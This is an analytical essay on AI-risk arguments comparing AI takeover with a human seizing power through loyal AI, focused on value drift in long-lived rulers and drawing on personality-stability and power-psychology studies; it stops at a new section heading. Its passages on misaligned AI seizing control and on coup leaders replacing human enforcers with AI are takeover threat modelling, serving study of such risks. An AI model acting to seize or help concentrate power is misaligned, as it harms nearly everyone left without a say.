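# Value drift in human rulers through life extension, enhancement, uploading and indefinitely long rule

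## The claim that human rule preserves human values

Value drift is a change in what an agent ultimately cares about that the agent's earlier self would not endorse. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly worry about it in machines, because a powerful AI system might start with acceptable goals and later steer the world toward different ones. But people's values change too, and nobody has observed what happens to the values of a person who rules for centuries, raises their own intelligence, moves into a computer or edits their own mind. Such changes bear on a common argument in AI safety, that rule by a few humans would at least keep the future guided by human values, whereas rule by a machine would not.

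A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, intended. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing out its goals, so it can come to pursue something else while still collecting the reward. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive control of the world against human wishes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group seizes that control, probably with AI that obeys them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely to try, and says they could succeed even in established democracies. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but a leader could instead use a loyal AI workforce that would not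 refuse.

A takeover by an AI and a takeover by a person using AI would both leave nearly everyone without a say. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, counts both among the most catastrophic outcomes. People still rank them because they have to decide what to work on. An AI that reliably follows orders is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize it.

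Much of the discussion of whether human or AI takeover would be worse goes back to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay that Tom Davidson of Forethought posted in January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk. One commenter there thought the useful question is how the average world under human-controlled AGI (AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person) compares with the average world that AGI controls. People tend to ask instead what the best possible future requires, this commenter wrote, and find that it requires human control of AGI. Another commenter recalled that several people had considered the matter before and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

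### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for preferring human takeover looks like this:

1. A human who takes over the world starts out with human values.
2. The ruler keeps those values.
3. So human values shape the future.
4. A misaligned AI has no such values, so under AI takeover human values do not shape the future.
5. So rule by a human is better than rule by a misaligned AI.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a future not shaped by human values is worth little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shaped much of the early thinking about AI risk, gave a classic defence of this assumption in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals) would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, a mind with nearly every human value but no capacity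 for boredom might spend the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience.

That supports the last two steps. But "inheritance" requires more than a human at the start. Yudkowsky thinks that changing human morals for the better, rather than at random, requires a criterion of what counts as better, and that this criterion exists physically only in human brains. In his view, if it is damaged in the wrong place, nothing remains that would want to repair it. He was writing against people who were happy to leave the future to minds unlike ours, but his reasoning also applies to a brain that began as a human one and has since lived nine hundred years and been given new hardware several times. Without step 2, the claim that the ruler keeps their values, human values shape the start of the reign and perhaps nothing after it.

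Defenders of human rule describe people as they are now and rarely state the assumption that a human ruler would stay that way. In the thread under Davidson's essay, one commenter argued that almost no competent human has human extinction as a goal, and another that most people's values require other people at least to exist. A third listed the advantages of "Stalin over Clippy", Clippy being an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips: humans sleep, need love and approval, die, and each have a single body that others can harm. Somebody replied that a human with strong AGI under their control might do without sleep, become immortal and build superhuman protection against assassins. The reply is a good one, because every item on the list is a fact about unaltered human bodies, and such a ruler would have both the means and a motive to alter theirs.

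Davidson argues similarly in the revised version of his Forethought essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He writes that we know a fair bit about human values, since most people like happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship. Our uncertainty about a random human's values may therefore be fairly narrow, while our uncertainty about an AI's is very wide. This is a reasonable way to estimate a ruler's values on the first day of their rule, but it is little help in predicting their values in the three-hundredth year.

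### What counts as drift

Values here are what an agent cares about for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Suppose a new ruler cares, for its own sake, that nobody goes hungry. She hands out grain, finds that cash works better, and switches, which changes only her means. Then she learns that a province she had been supplying grows plenty of its own food, and she stops the payments there because her beliefs have changed. Later an adviser persuades her that if hunger is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in animals too, and she begins to care about theirs. This time her values have changed, but through an argument she would have accepted when she took power. Philosophers would call this reflection. Now suppose that eighty years of praise have left her caring mainly about the statues people put up to thank her, and that the hungry bore her. This change, which would have appalled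 her when she took power, is value drift.

A ruler's conduct is poor evidence of which of these has happened. Davidson points out that people with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a taste for manipulation) often behave badly for instrumental reasons, and that a secure ruler with amazing technology would have fewer such reasons, so a tyrant might behave better once in power without any change in values. One commenter under his essay noted that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with other people, since they needed cooperation. A ruler who no longer needs cooperation may therefore stop being kind, also without any change in values.

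Drift is not bad by definition either. A cruel ruler whose cruelty wore off over a century would have drifted, and everyone else would be better off. The definition uses the agent's own earlier standpoint. For the argument about human rule, the relevant standpoint is that of the person who took power, because step 1 is about that person's values.

Step 2 needs rewording, since a ruler who reflects does not keep exactly the same values. A defender should probably weaken it to say that the ruler's values change only in ways the earlier self would endorse, and in that sense do not drift. This version is more plausible, but it provides less stability than it may seem to. Yudkowsky has argued about AI that false beliefs are corrected when the predictions they lead to fail, but goals are not corrected in the same way, so a mind that resolves the conflicts among its goals could end up with any of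 a great many sets of goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks which part of that argument fails to apply to humans. Human minds also have competing motives, and different people start resolving them from different places.

Carlsmith's essay also bears on how much drift would matter, because he follows the idea that value is fragile further than its proponents usually do. The argument is roughly that two goals can agree in all ordinary cases and still diverge when a very powerful agent searches a vastly larger range of options for whatever scores highest on one of them. He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a religious believer both approve of charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. Taken to its limit, the utilitarian's doctrine fills the universe with rats on heroin,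 while the believer's has everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith shows where these premises lead if nobody qualifies them. If small differences in values are so ruinous, they should be ruinous between two humans, or between one person and the same person later, as well as between humans and machines. You might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, and your heart is never quite the same again, "and not because of Reason". On the strictest view of fragility, your later self is then as bad as the paperclip machine, and the only safe dictator is you at this exact moment. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and thinks that a great many humans would do far better than the paperclip machine.

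The more fragile value is, the worse a misaligned AI looks, but the less a human ruler can change before the result is just as bad. If value is sturdier, a ruler can drift somewhat without harm, but an AI that is only somewhat misaligned may also preserve much of what is valuable. A defender of human rule who treats the AI's differences as fatal and the ruler's as tolerable needs some reason to think that human changes are safer. One possible reason is that humans share bodies, genes and a long upbringing among other humans, which may keep a changing person within a familiar range. Carlsmith grants these similarities but observes that nobody has shown them to be enough. A ruler who alters their body and outlives everyone they grew up with would also lose some of these similarities.

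A ruler's values could change in four ways. A ruler whom medicine keeps alive for centuries will accumulate experiences, losses and habits that no human has yet had. Power may change a ruler through flattery, obedience and the absence of anyone who can say no. Altering the brain with drugs or implants, or scanning it and running a working model of it on a computer, may shift what the ruler cares about as a side effect. A ruler may also edit their own desires on purpose, including any desire to reverse the edits.

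### How the question came up

Most of Davidson's essay compares the likely character of an AI that would seize power with that of a human who would, and he ends up leaning toward the view that AI takeover would be less bad. He also considers the objection that an AI's values might be alien. He expects that they will not be, because he thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AI systems both learn. But he doubts this partly because of "big ontological shifts", meaning changes in the basic concepts with which a mind describes the world. A thousand years ago, he writes, people might have said that only God was good, and those morals did not survive scientific and intellectual progress. He suggests that an AI's values might become alien to us through similar shifts.

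He answers very briefly that human values have changed before as knowledge grew and could well change again under continued human control, so he finds the worry "over-egged".

This is a fair point about the comparison, since a risk on both sides is no reason to prefer either. But it depends on not assuming step 2, and it leaves open how large the two shifts would be. The medieval example is also weaker than it looks. Davidson adds in a parenthesis that people then also really loved friendships, stories, games and food. If so, the change was largely in beliefs about what is good, and the underlying loves mostly survived. The change also took place over about forty generations, each of which learned its morals young. The values of a single mind that lasted the whole thousand years might change much less, or much more.

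Two replies on LessWrong developed this point. One commenter doubted that human and AI takeovers are fully distinct, because any human who takes over the world will see, decide and act largely through AI, and any AI that takes over will be a product of human design and training. The commenter then imagined Elon Musk making himself "emperor of known space" by way of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and Grok, his AI company's chatbot, and asked how likely the resulting being would be to want things that are good, bad, "or just alien and weird". Nobody in the thread offered an estimate. The example casts doubt on step 1 as well as step 2, because if the merger comes before the takeover, it is unclear whether the ruler starts out with human values.

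The other reply defended human rule on different grounds, arguing that all but the very worst human takeovers are much easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because humans are open to many more, and better understood, processes for changing their minds and morals. The commenter said this holds until the ruler has changed their own biology and neurology so much that the word "human" may no longer apply. Someone objected that a human who had seized power would ask a superintelligent AI how to cement it. The commenter agreed, giving becoming immortal and replacing relationships with other people as examples. But the commenter argued that a human would still be easier to kill than such an AI, easier for others to influence, and more likely to value the whole range of things that humans care about.

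This argument is better than the five steps, but it is in tension with them. The five steps work only if the ruler's values stay the same, while recovery from a bad ruler requires those values to change or the ruler to die. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to believe that good values tend to last and bad ones tend not to, which is a substantial claim about psychology.

Seth Herd believes something close to this claim. In August 2026 he and a writer called cousin_it published a debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, in which cousin_it predicted that an overlord with a flattering AI would come to see other people as less important or less real. In a longer companion piece, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd agrees that a ruler's starting values probably will not determine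 the long-run outcome. He expects decades or centuries of secure reflection to determine it, mostly for the better, and he doubts that people typically prevent themselves from changing their minds. Yet in the comments on the debate he writes, "I don't expect anyone to change their values." The two statements are consistent if only the ruler's understanding of what their values require changes, which would be a matter of belief or reflection rather than value drift.

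A commenter on the debate saw a gap in this argument. Herd seems to assume that the ruler has a small constant chance ε each day of asking the AI for the kind of growth that leads to a good future, so the request becomes nearly certain given enough days. But the ruler could just as well first make some strange request to modify themselves that leaves ε effectively zero. If the daily chance of that request is δ and both chances stay constant, the probability that growth comes first is about ε/(ε + δ), and a longer reign does not improve it.

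## Life extension: how long a ruler could reign and how far values move with time

Herd expects a secure ruler to reflect for decades or centuries, and the commenter who answered him imagined a reign long enough for even unlikely requests to come up. Real rulers have not had that much time. Radical life extension, medicine that slows or stops ageing enough for people to live for centuries, would keep rulers from dying of old age but would not protect them from rivals.

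### How long a reign could last

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power four years longer if nobody aged. He gave this estimate in a podcast interview published as *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018).

Sandberg started with political scientists' databases of political leaders' careers, along with measures of how authoritarian the leaders were. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to these data, which estimates how much a given characteristic, here age, multiplies the chance that a ruler still in power will lose it in the coming year. He then removed the effect of age and calculated how long such rulers would last. The original average reign was "something like 12 years or more", and ending ageing would lengthen it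 by about a third.

The effect is small because old age is a minor cause of dictators losing power. Sandberg says a new dictator has many enemies and runs a high risk of falling quickly. The risk drops as he removes his competitors, stays fairly low for a while, and then slowly climbs, partly because he is getting old. Most dictators fall to members of their own inner circle, who want the job and tire of waiting for it. An ageless dictator would keep them waiting longer, which might give them more reason to overthrow him.

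The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Stalin had a research programme to make himself immortal, and that if it had worked, there is an 80% probability that he would still be ruling the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks Stalin had solved the problem of gaining and keeping absolute power, and that once he had nuclear weapons, nothing outside the country could have coerced him. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors made changes that he would have shot people for suggesting, which Caplan takes as evidence that Stalin's survival had held the system in place.

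When the interviewer asked him about Sandberg's result, Caplan replied that he does not see it in the hardcore totalitarian regimes, which try to control every important part of life. Of those he had named, he said, only Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia ended before its leader died. It had no nuclear weapons and fell to a Vietnamese invasion.

The two estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. If a ruler's chance of losing power is the same every year, the average reign in years is one divided by that chance. An average of 16 years (Sandberg's 12 plus four) means a chance of about 6% a year. Caplan was speaking in 2018, 65 years after Stalin died, and an 80% chance of staying in power for 65 more years implies a chance of losing it of about 0.3% a year. Sandberg's rate is nearly twenty times Caplan's.

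Part of that gap exists because Sandberg and Caplan are describing different rulers. Sandberg's average includes unstable juntas as well as rulers like Stalin, who by 1953 had long since survived the dangerous early years. But Caplan's evidence is thin. His examples were the Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and Cambodia, and foreign armies destroyed two of these four regimes. Hitler did kill himself, but only when Soviet troops had nearly reached his bunker. That leaves Stalin and Mao as the two who kept total control until they died. People also tend to call a ruler's control total partly because nobody broke it, which biases the category towards rulers who stayed in power.

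Still, Caplan is looking at the kind of ruler who matters most here. Over centuries, outcomes depend much more on the few longest reigns than on the average one, and the historical record is a very poor guide to which rulers would have them. Suppose that out of a hundred ageless dictators, 98 have a one-in-sixteen chance of losing power each year, while two have found a way to cut it to one in a thousand. After thirty years about 16 would still be in power, 14 of them ordinary dictators who had been lucky. Nobody could tell from the length of their reigns which two were different, and because real dictators age, the record offers little evidence beyond about this point. Yet those two would reign for a thousand years each on average, and together they would account for more than half of the hundred dictators' total years in power. They would raise the average reign from 16 years to about 36,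 so Sandberg's model could fit every dictator in his data and still be badly wrong about a world without ageing.

Small changes in a ruler's yearly risk of removal greatly affect the chance of reigning for a century. If the risk is 5% each year, that chance is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 1% it is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%.

Medicine cannot take a ruler very far down that scale, because most of the danger comes from other people. AI might. The loyal AI workforce that Forethought expects a coup leader to rely on would be at least as useful afterwards. AI systems that did the work of the generals, bodyguards and secret police would replace the very people who, on Sandberg's account, bring most dictators down. If this removed nine-tenths of the risk that remains once ageing has gone, the average reign would rise from 16 years to 160. A reign of centuries would need the medicine as well, of course,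 but the medicine by itself adds four years. (All this assumes that the AI systems stay loyal. If they do not, the ruler has a different problem.)

Someone who ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals either. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have failed to last mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. Those countries grew richer, gained a military edge, and gave totalitarian leaders something to compare their own system with. He thinks the Soviet Union could have survived if its leaders had not lost faith in it. Without any outside example, he says, such a government might last 1,000 or 10,000 years. If he is right, the Soviet leaders' convictions did change. But they were a succession of different men who could see a richer world across the border, so this is weak evidence that one man left alone would have lost his faith too.

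At least some current rulers would like to live longer. In September 2025, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, a broadcast accidentally picked up his conversation with Xi Jinping about living to 150. Putin said that with biotechnology people could keep having organs transplanted and "even achieve immortality", according to *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Russia has a state anti-ageing project, which a source close to the Kremlin attributed to "an obsession amplified by lobbying". Meduza has reported that Mikhail Kovalchuk, a close friend of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, may have been one of the main forces behind the project.

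Life extension research is at an early stage. In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute and a Moscow surgery centre announced a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates, which they will use to study how ageing works. The institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys, and its scientists are examining the blood vessels, brains and other organs of primates aged from 18 to over 30. Sandberg said in 2018 that interventions against ageing were starting to work really well in the lab but would take a long while to reach the clinic. The Russian programme is consistent with that forecast, since it is still collecting samples for basic research eight years later. Any treatments it leads to may come too late for Putin, who is 74.

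### How much people change in one lifetime

The nearest thing to evidence on how much a ruler would change over several centuries comes from psychological studies that measure the same people's personalities decades apart. These studies usually report a rank-order correlation, which measures how well people keep their places relative to one another. For sociability, the correlation is 1 if everyone has the same rank as a pensioner that they had as a teenager, and 0 if their rank as a teenager doesn't help predict their rank as a pensioner.

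*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) is one of the best of these studies. It covers 1,795 Americans who described themselves on a questionnaire in high school in 1960 and on a shorter version fifty years later. The correlation between the two sets of answers averaged .23 across ten traits, ranging from .09 for impulsiveness to .34 for "culture", an appreciation of beautiful things and good taste. People answer such questionnaires a little differently from one week to the next, which makes them look less consistent than they are. Correcting for this raised the average to .31, but the correction depends on a retest of only 38 people.

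A longer study found even less stability. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, studied 1,208 Scottish children whose teachers had rated them at about 14 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the six showed a significant positive correlation with the teacher's rating. A more elaborate model, which allowed for the habits of different kinds of rater, gave .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, though the second figure just missed statistical significance.

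Damian and colleagues think the method may explain this result, because the Scottish study measured each characteristic with a single question, which different people answered at the two ages. They are probably right, since even at 77 the participants' ratings of themselves correlated at only .26 to .48 with their friends' ratings of them. A teacher's rating could hardly have closely matched the participant's own rating 63 years later, even if nobody had changed.

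Both studies also start in adolescence, when people change quickly, but few people come to rule a country at 16. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and compared people of different ages over the same interval of 6.7 years. The correlation between earlier and later scores was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, and levelled out at about .74 between 50 and 70. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study of men who took a personality test in middle age and again thirty years later, at an average age of 77. The correlations for the test's 13 scales ranged from .28 to .74, although only 99 men took it twice. Correlations were lower for Harvard graduates tested at about 22 and again at about 67, at .19 to .38 for three traits.

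Researchers disagree about whether personality becomes less stable again in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, note that several studies found a decline after midlife but a recent one with better methods did not. If failing health causes any such decline, a ruler who remains physically fifty would avoid it and might keep a midlife level of stability indefinitely.

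Rank-order correlations don't detect changes that everyone undergoes equally. If everyone had lost the same amount of interest in other people by age three hundred, the correlation would still be 1. Psychologists therefore also compare averages. In the fifty-year American study, the average person changed by a little over half a standard deviation per trait (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person and the average). On average, participants became calmer, tidier, more responsible, more sensitive to other people, more self-confident and more ready to lead.

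This mildly supports the view, which Herd shares, that a ruler will improve with time. But much of the change is growing up, and most of that should be over before anyone takes power. It also isn't clear that more self-confidence would make a dictator better.

*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a review of longitudinal studies by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, found that measures of maladaptive traits were less stable than measures of adaptive ones. This finding also supports Herd less than it first seems to, because low stability means that people change in both directions. Some people lose a nasty trait while others acquire it, so the finding does not imply that bad rulers will recover while good ones stay good.

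None of these studies measures values. Personality traits are habitual ways of thinking, feeling and behaving, and a person can keep all of them while their values change. The ruler who came to care more about her statues than about the hungry could be as conscientious and sociable as before, but apply her conscientiousness to the statues. A ruler could also become withdrawn and irritable while caring about the hungry as much as ever.

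Psychologists have more direct measures of values. The best known is Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire, in which people say how important various aims are to them. Researchers sort the answers into ten basic values, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. They have given the questionnaire repeatedly to the same people, but mostly over years rather than decades, so for longer intervals they have to use personality as a proxy for values. Even a fifty-year study with Schwartz's questionnaire could show only that a person had come to care less about tradition, not whether reflection or drift caused the change.

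### Extending the curve to centuries

Suppose the correlation after ten years is 0.8 for middle-aged adults. This is roughly what Roberts and DelVecchio's figure of 0.74 over 6.7 years implies after correcting for measurement error. If their questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.85 (where 1 would mean no error), the true correlation is about 0.87 over 6.7 years and 0.81 over ten. The correlation after a hundred years depends on why it falls.

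Changes in values may accumulate. In each decade, a person would keep part of what set their values apart from the average, and new influences would supply the rest. If a person's values one decade apart have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation after n decades would be 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Alternatively, part of what sets a person apart may never change, perhaps because it comes from their genes. Suppose half of the variation between people is permanent and the other half fades, with a correlation of 0.6 from one decade to the next. The overall correlation after n decades is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ, which is also 0.8 after ten years but levels off at 0.5.

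| Years | Change accumulates without limit | Half of the variation is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Even at thirty years, the two columns differ by only 0.10. A correlation from 99 men, the number in the study of middle-aged men, has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a study of that size couldn't reliably distinguish the two models, and the studies that could are the hardest to do.

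If these numbers applied to concern for other people, then after a century of accumulating change, a ruler who started out with more of it than 98% of the population would have about a 41% chance of caring less about others than the average person does. After three centuries the chance would be 50%, and the ruler's initial concern would no longer help predict their current concern. If half of the variation between people were permanent, the chance would be about 12% at either date.

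For a ruler who starts out crueller than 98% of people, the same percentages give the chance of becoming kinder than average. In both models, a cruel ruler is as likely to stay cruel as an equally kind ruler is to stay kind, so neither model supports relying on good values to last and bad ones to wear off.

Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, argued that single correlations cannot settle how stable people are, and that psychologists should look at the whole pattern over time and what produces it. Their model has three parts. Random events change people, and on their own would eventually reduce the correlation between earlier and later measurements of a trait to zero. People also shape their surroundings, which then shape them, as when a sociable person makes friends who keep them sociable. Finally, some influences, such as genes, remain constant, which stops the correlation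 from reaching zero.

Their model was fitted to the studies then available, none of which covered more than thirty years. It predicted that correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about .20, before correction for measurement error. Damian and colleagues later obtained fifty-year data, and the average correlation was .23, close to the prediction.

The prediction was less accurate for individual traits. Fraley and Roberts expected openness to experience to have the lowest floor, at .18, and conscientiousness the highest, at .36. In the fifty-year data, the scale closest to openness had the highest correlation, and impulsiveness, one of three scales related to conscientiousness, had the lowest. Also, a single correlation of .23 at fifty years is not enough to show that the curve has flattened, because a curve still falling toward zero would pass through .23 too.

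Comparing the fifty-year study with shorter ones also fails to settle whether the correlation levels off, because the result depends on the assumed rate of change. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) works through some early data in which the correlation over one year was .96. If change accumulated at that rate, the correlation would be about .65 after ten years, though the post warns that the rate may not be constant. After fifty years it would be about .13, well below the .31 that Damian and colleagues found after correcting for error, which would suggest levelling off. At the slower rate, with a correlation of .8 over each decade, it would be .33 after fifty years, almost exactly what they found, without any levelling off. Allowing for the faster change of late adolescence lowers this to about .24, so the data do seem to favour a floor, but only weakly, since the corrected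 figure depends on those 38 retests.

Other psychologists have argued for a much higher floor, but one of them, Ulrich Schimmack, later concluded that his model had overestimated how much of the variation in personality is permanent. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) combined many longitudinal studies in a model that allows for both lasting traits and passing states. According to *Open SOEP* (2019), on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, about 70% of the reliable variation in personality was lasting. Another post, *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), gives 80% for the oldest group and reports that the correlation reaches its floor very quickly. If so, people should look as similar to their old selves after twenty years as after ten. Schimmack tested this on MIDUS, a large American panel, and found that it did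 not hold.

Some levelling off is more likely than none. A floor of 0.5 for a ruler who takes power in middle age is a guess, between the .20 that Fraley and Roberts predicted for adolescents and Schimmack's 80%. The low figures for the Harvard graduates suggest that 0.5 may be too high.

Both models also assume that the variation in values among people does not grow. As influences accumulate, each person is pulled back toward the average, so even if a ruler's values have zero correlation with their earlier ones, the two differ only as much as the values of two randomly chosen people. That may be a serious loss if the ruler was unusually good to begin with, but it is a much smaller change than acquiring the values of a machine built to maximize paperclips.

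Suppose instead that nothing pulls people back toward the average, and each decade adds a random change that is never reversed, again large enough to give a correlation of 0.8 after ten years. After three centuries, people would differ from one another more than four times as much as they do now, and a typical three-hundred-year-old would have more extreme values than almost anyone alive today. Yet the correlation with their starting point would be about 0.24, far higher than the 0.001 in the table. A fairly respectable correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a ruler has stayed within the human range.

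Ordinary lives do not seem to go like this. If they did, people in their sixties would differ from one another nearly twice as much as teenagers do, and judging by questionnaires, they do not. Something limits how far people drift, and whether it would also limit a long-lived ruler depends on what it is. Genes would keep having their effect unless the ruler altered them. Damian and colleagues also mention that people seek out consistent roles and surroundings, and a ruler who kept the same job and palace for three hundred years would have more consistency than anyone in history. But some of the limit probably comes from other people, who object when a friend becomes odd or unkind, and people tend to object less to someone powerful.

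No data can settle this for a three-hundred-year-old, because nobody has lived that long. The longest of these studies covers 63 years, and in that time death and refusals cut its sample from 1,208 to 174. Three centuries is almost five times as long as that study. The brain might also behave differently at that age. Sandberg points out that nobody has ever been seen to run out of memory, but he thinks a brain may eventually reach a limit and have to forget things as it learns new ones. He also says that people store a rough representation of what happened and rebuild the rest each time they remember it, which is why witnesses are unreliable. If a ruler in the third century of a reign tried to check whether they still wanted the same things as at the start, they would be relying on a memory that they had rebuilt many times, probably under the influence of what they wanted now.

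## What holding power does to a person's values

The people in the personality studies had to answer to bosses, neighbours and spouses. Rulers answer to fewer people, and they often behave badly. There are three common explanations, and only the third could be value drift. The first is selection, since people who care little about others may be more willing to do what it takes to gain power. The second is release, meaning that power removes the penalties that kept people from doing what they already wanted. The third is that power may change what people want.

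If selection or release explains a tyrant, his values may never have moved, and the mistake was to think well of him at the start. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, set out a simple model of a leader's choices that helps to separate the three. Slightly simplified, the leader's satisfaction is

U = L + l·x − c·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what the leader starts with, x is how much the leader takes from the group, l is the gain from each unit taken, and n is the most that the group's norms allow. The leader feels discomfort c for each unit taken beyond n, so taking more than n is worthwhile only if l is greater than c. On the selection account, people with a low c end up in charge. On the release account, c stays the same, but office brings bigger gains or fewer punishments. If power changes people, c falls, which is what Bendahan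 and colleagues assume.

Random assignment rules out selection, because ambitious people are no more likely than others to be given power. It is harder to tell whether power changes what people want or only releases them to act on wants they already had. Release should appear as soon as constraints are removed and end when they return, whereas a change in wants could build up while power stays constant and persist after it is lost. Another test would be to give powerless people a chance to take money with no risk of discovery. If they took as much as powerful people do, power would have added nothing to what the powerful want.

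It is also possible that c falls when people gain power and recovers when they lose it. A president who leaves after four years would then regain their old values, but a ruler who never leaves office would not.

### Experiments on power

Much of the later research builds on a theory from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003), by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They proposed that power makes people attend to rewards and act on impulse, while powerlessness makes them watch for threats and hold back. In one experiment they described, researchers put students in groups of three, had one grade the other two, and later brought in a plate of five cookies. The graders were more likely to take a second cookie and to eat with their mouths open.

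In this theory, power mostly frees people to act on desires they already have, since the students presumably wanted the cookie anyway. An experiment by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) supports that reading. They seated people in either a professor's chair or a guest's chair and had them divide tasks with a partner who had not arrived. In the professor's chair, people who generally look after others took on more of the work, while people who think in terms of fair exchange left more for the partner. If power simply made people selfish, both groups should have left more for the partner.

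Other experiments tested whether power stops people from noticing what others think. In the first experiment in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. About a third of the high-power group drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to others, compared with 12% of the low-power group. In two further experiments, high-power participants made less allowance for other people not knowing what they themselves knew.

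These results have replicated poorly. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the experiments with 2,969 people and found a difference between the groups of 0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.10), compared with 0.77 in the original. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead test in person and online. Only their online American sample leaned in the predicted direction, and the overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33 (1 would mean no effect).

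Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes. They may be right, but that would make recall experiments a poor guide to rulers, who don't need to remember having power.

The evidence on generosity is also weak. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 comparisons between people made to feel powerful and people made to feel powerless. On average the two groups were about equally helpful, whether the experimenters had put the powerful in charge of others or only had them remember being in charge. But the powerful helped much more when other people could see them (by 0.75 standard deviations, in ten comparisons) and perhaps less when nobody could (by 0.37, in thirteen, with an interval that just includes zero).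 A general loss of concern for others should have reduced helping in public too, so this looks more like a concern for reputation, which a secure ruler would hardly need. However, the contrast is based on few studies, and the published table contains errors, since several of its negative effects have confidence intervals that are entirely positive.

Bendahan and colleagues ran better experiments, because their leaders had real control over real money. In the first, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to lead either one follower or three. Each leader could keep a default split, share more equally, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points while the followers lost 180. The estimated chance that a leader chose to profit at the group's expense was 39% with one follower and three options, 61% with three followers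 and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options.

The second experiment had 168 leaders and ran for fifteen rounds. All the participants said beforehand what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The experimenters gave 72 leaders two more followers after the fifth round and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those without extra power never chose that option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with extra power. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but their honesty did not prevent power from affecting them. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

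This experiment rules out selection and shows that power can make people break a rule they have just endorsed, but it is much weaker evidence that their values changed. With three followers instead of one, the selfish option took 20 points from each person rather than 60 from one, which would be easier to choose for a leader who cares how much any single person loses. The fourth option tripled the reward, from about one dollar a round to three, and a person can break a norm for three dollars but not for one without any change in values. The timing also suggests that power let leaders act on values they already had. The estimated chance that a high-power leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when followers were added, and then to 39% when the larger prize appeared. The experiment never took the power away, so it could not show whether any change would persist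 without it.

Mead and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether power changes a person, by giving people power and then measuring their narcissism. Scores on the exploitative, entitled component of narcissism rose among people with high testosterone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that power changes what people want. But feeling entitled to more during a laboratory session is very different from having new values after ten years of rule.

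### Leaders in office

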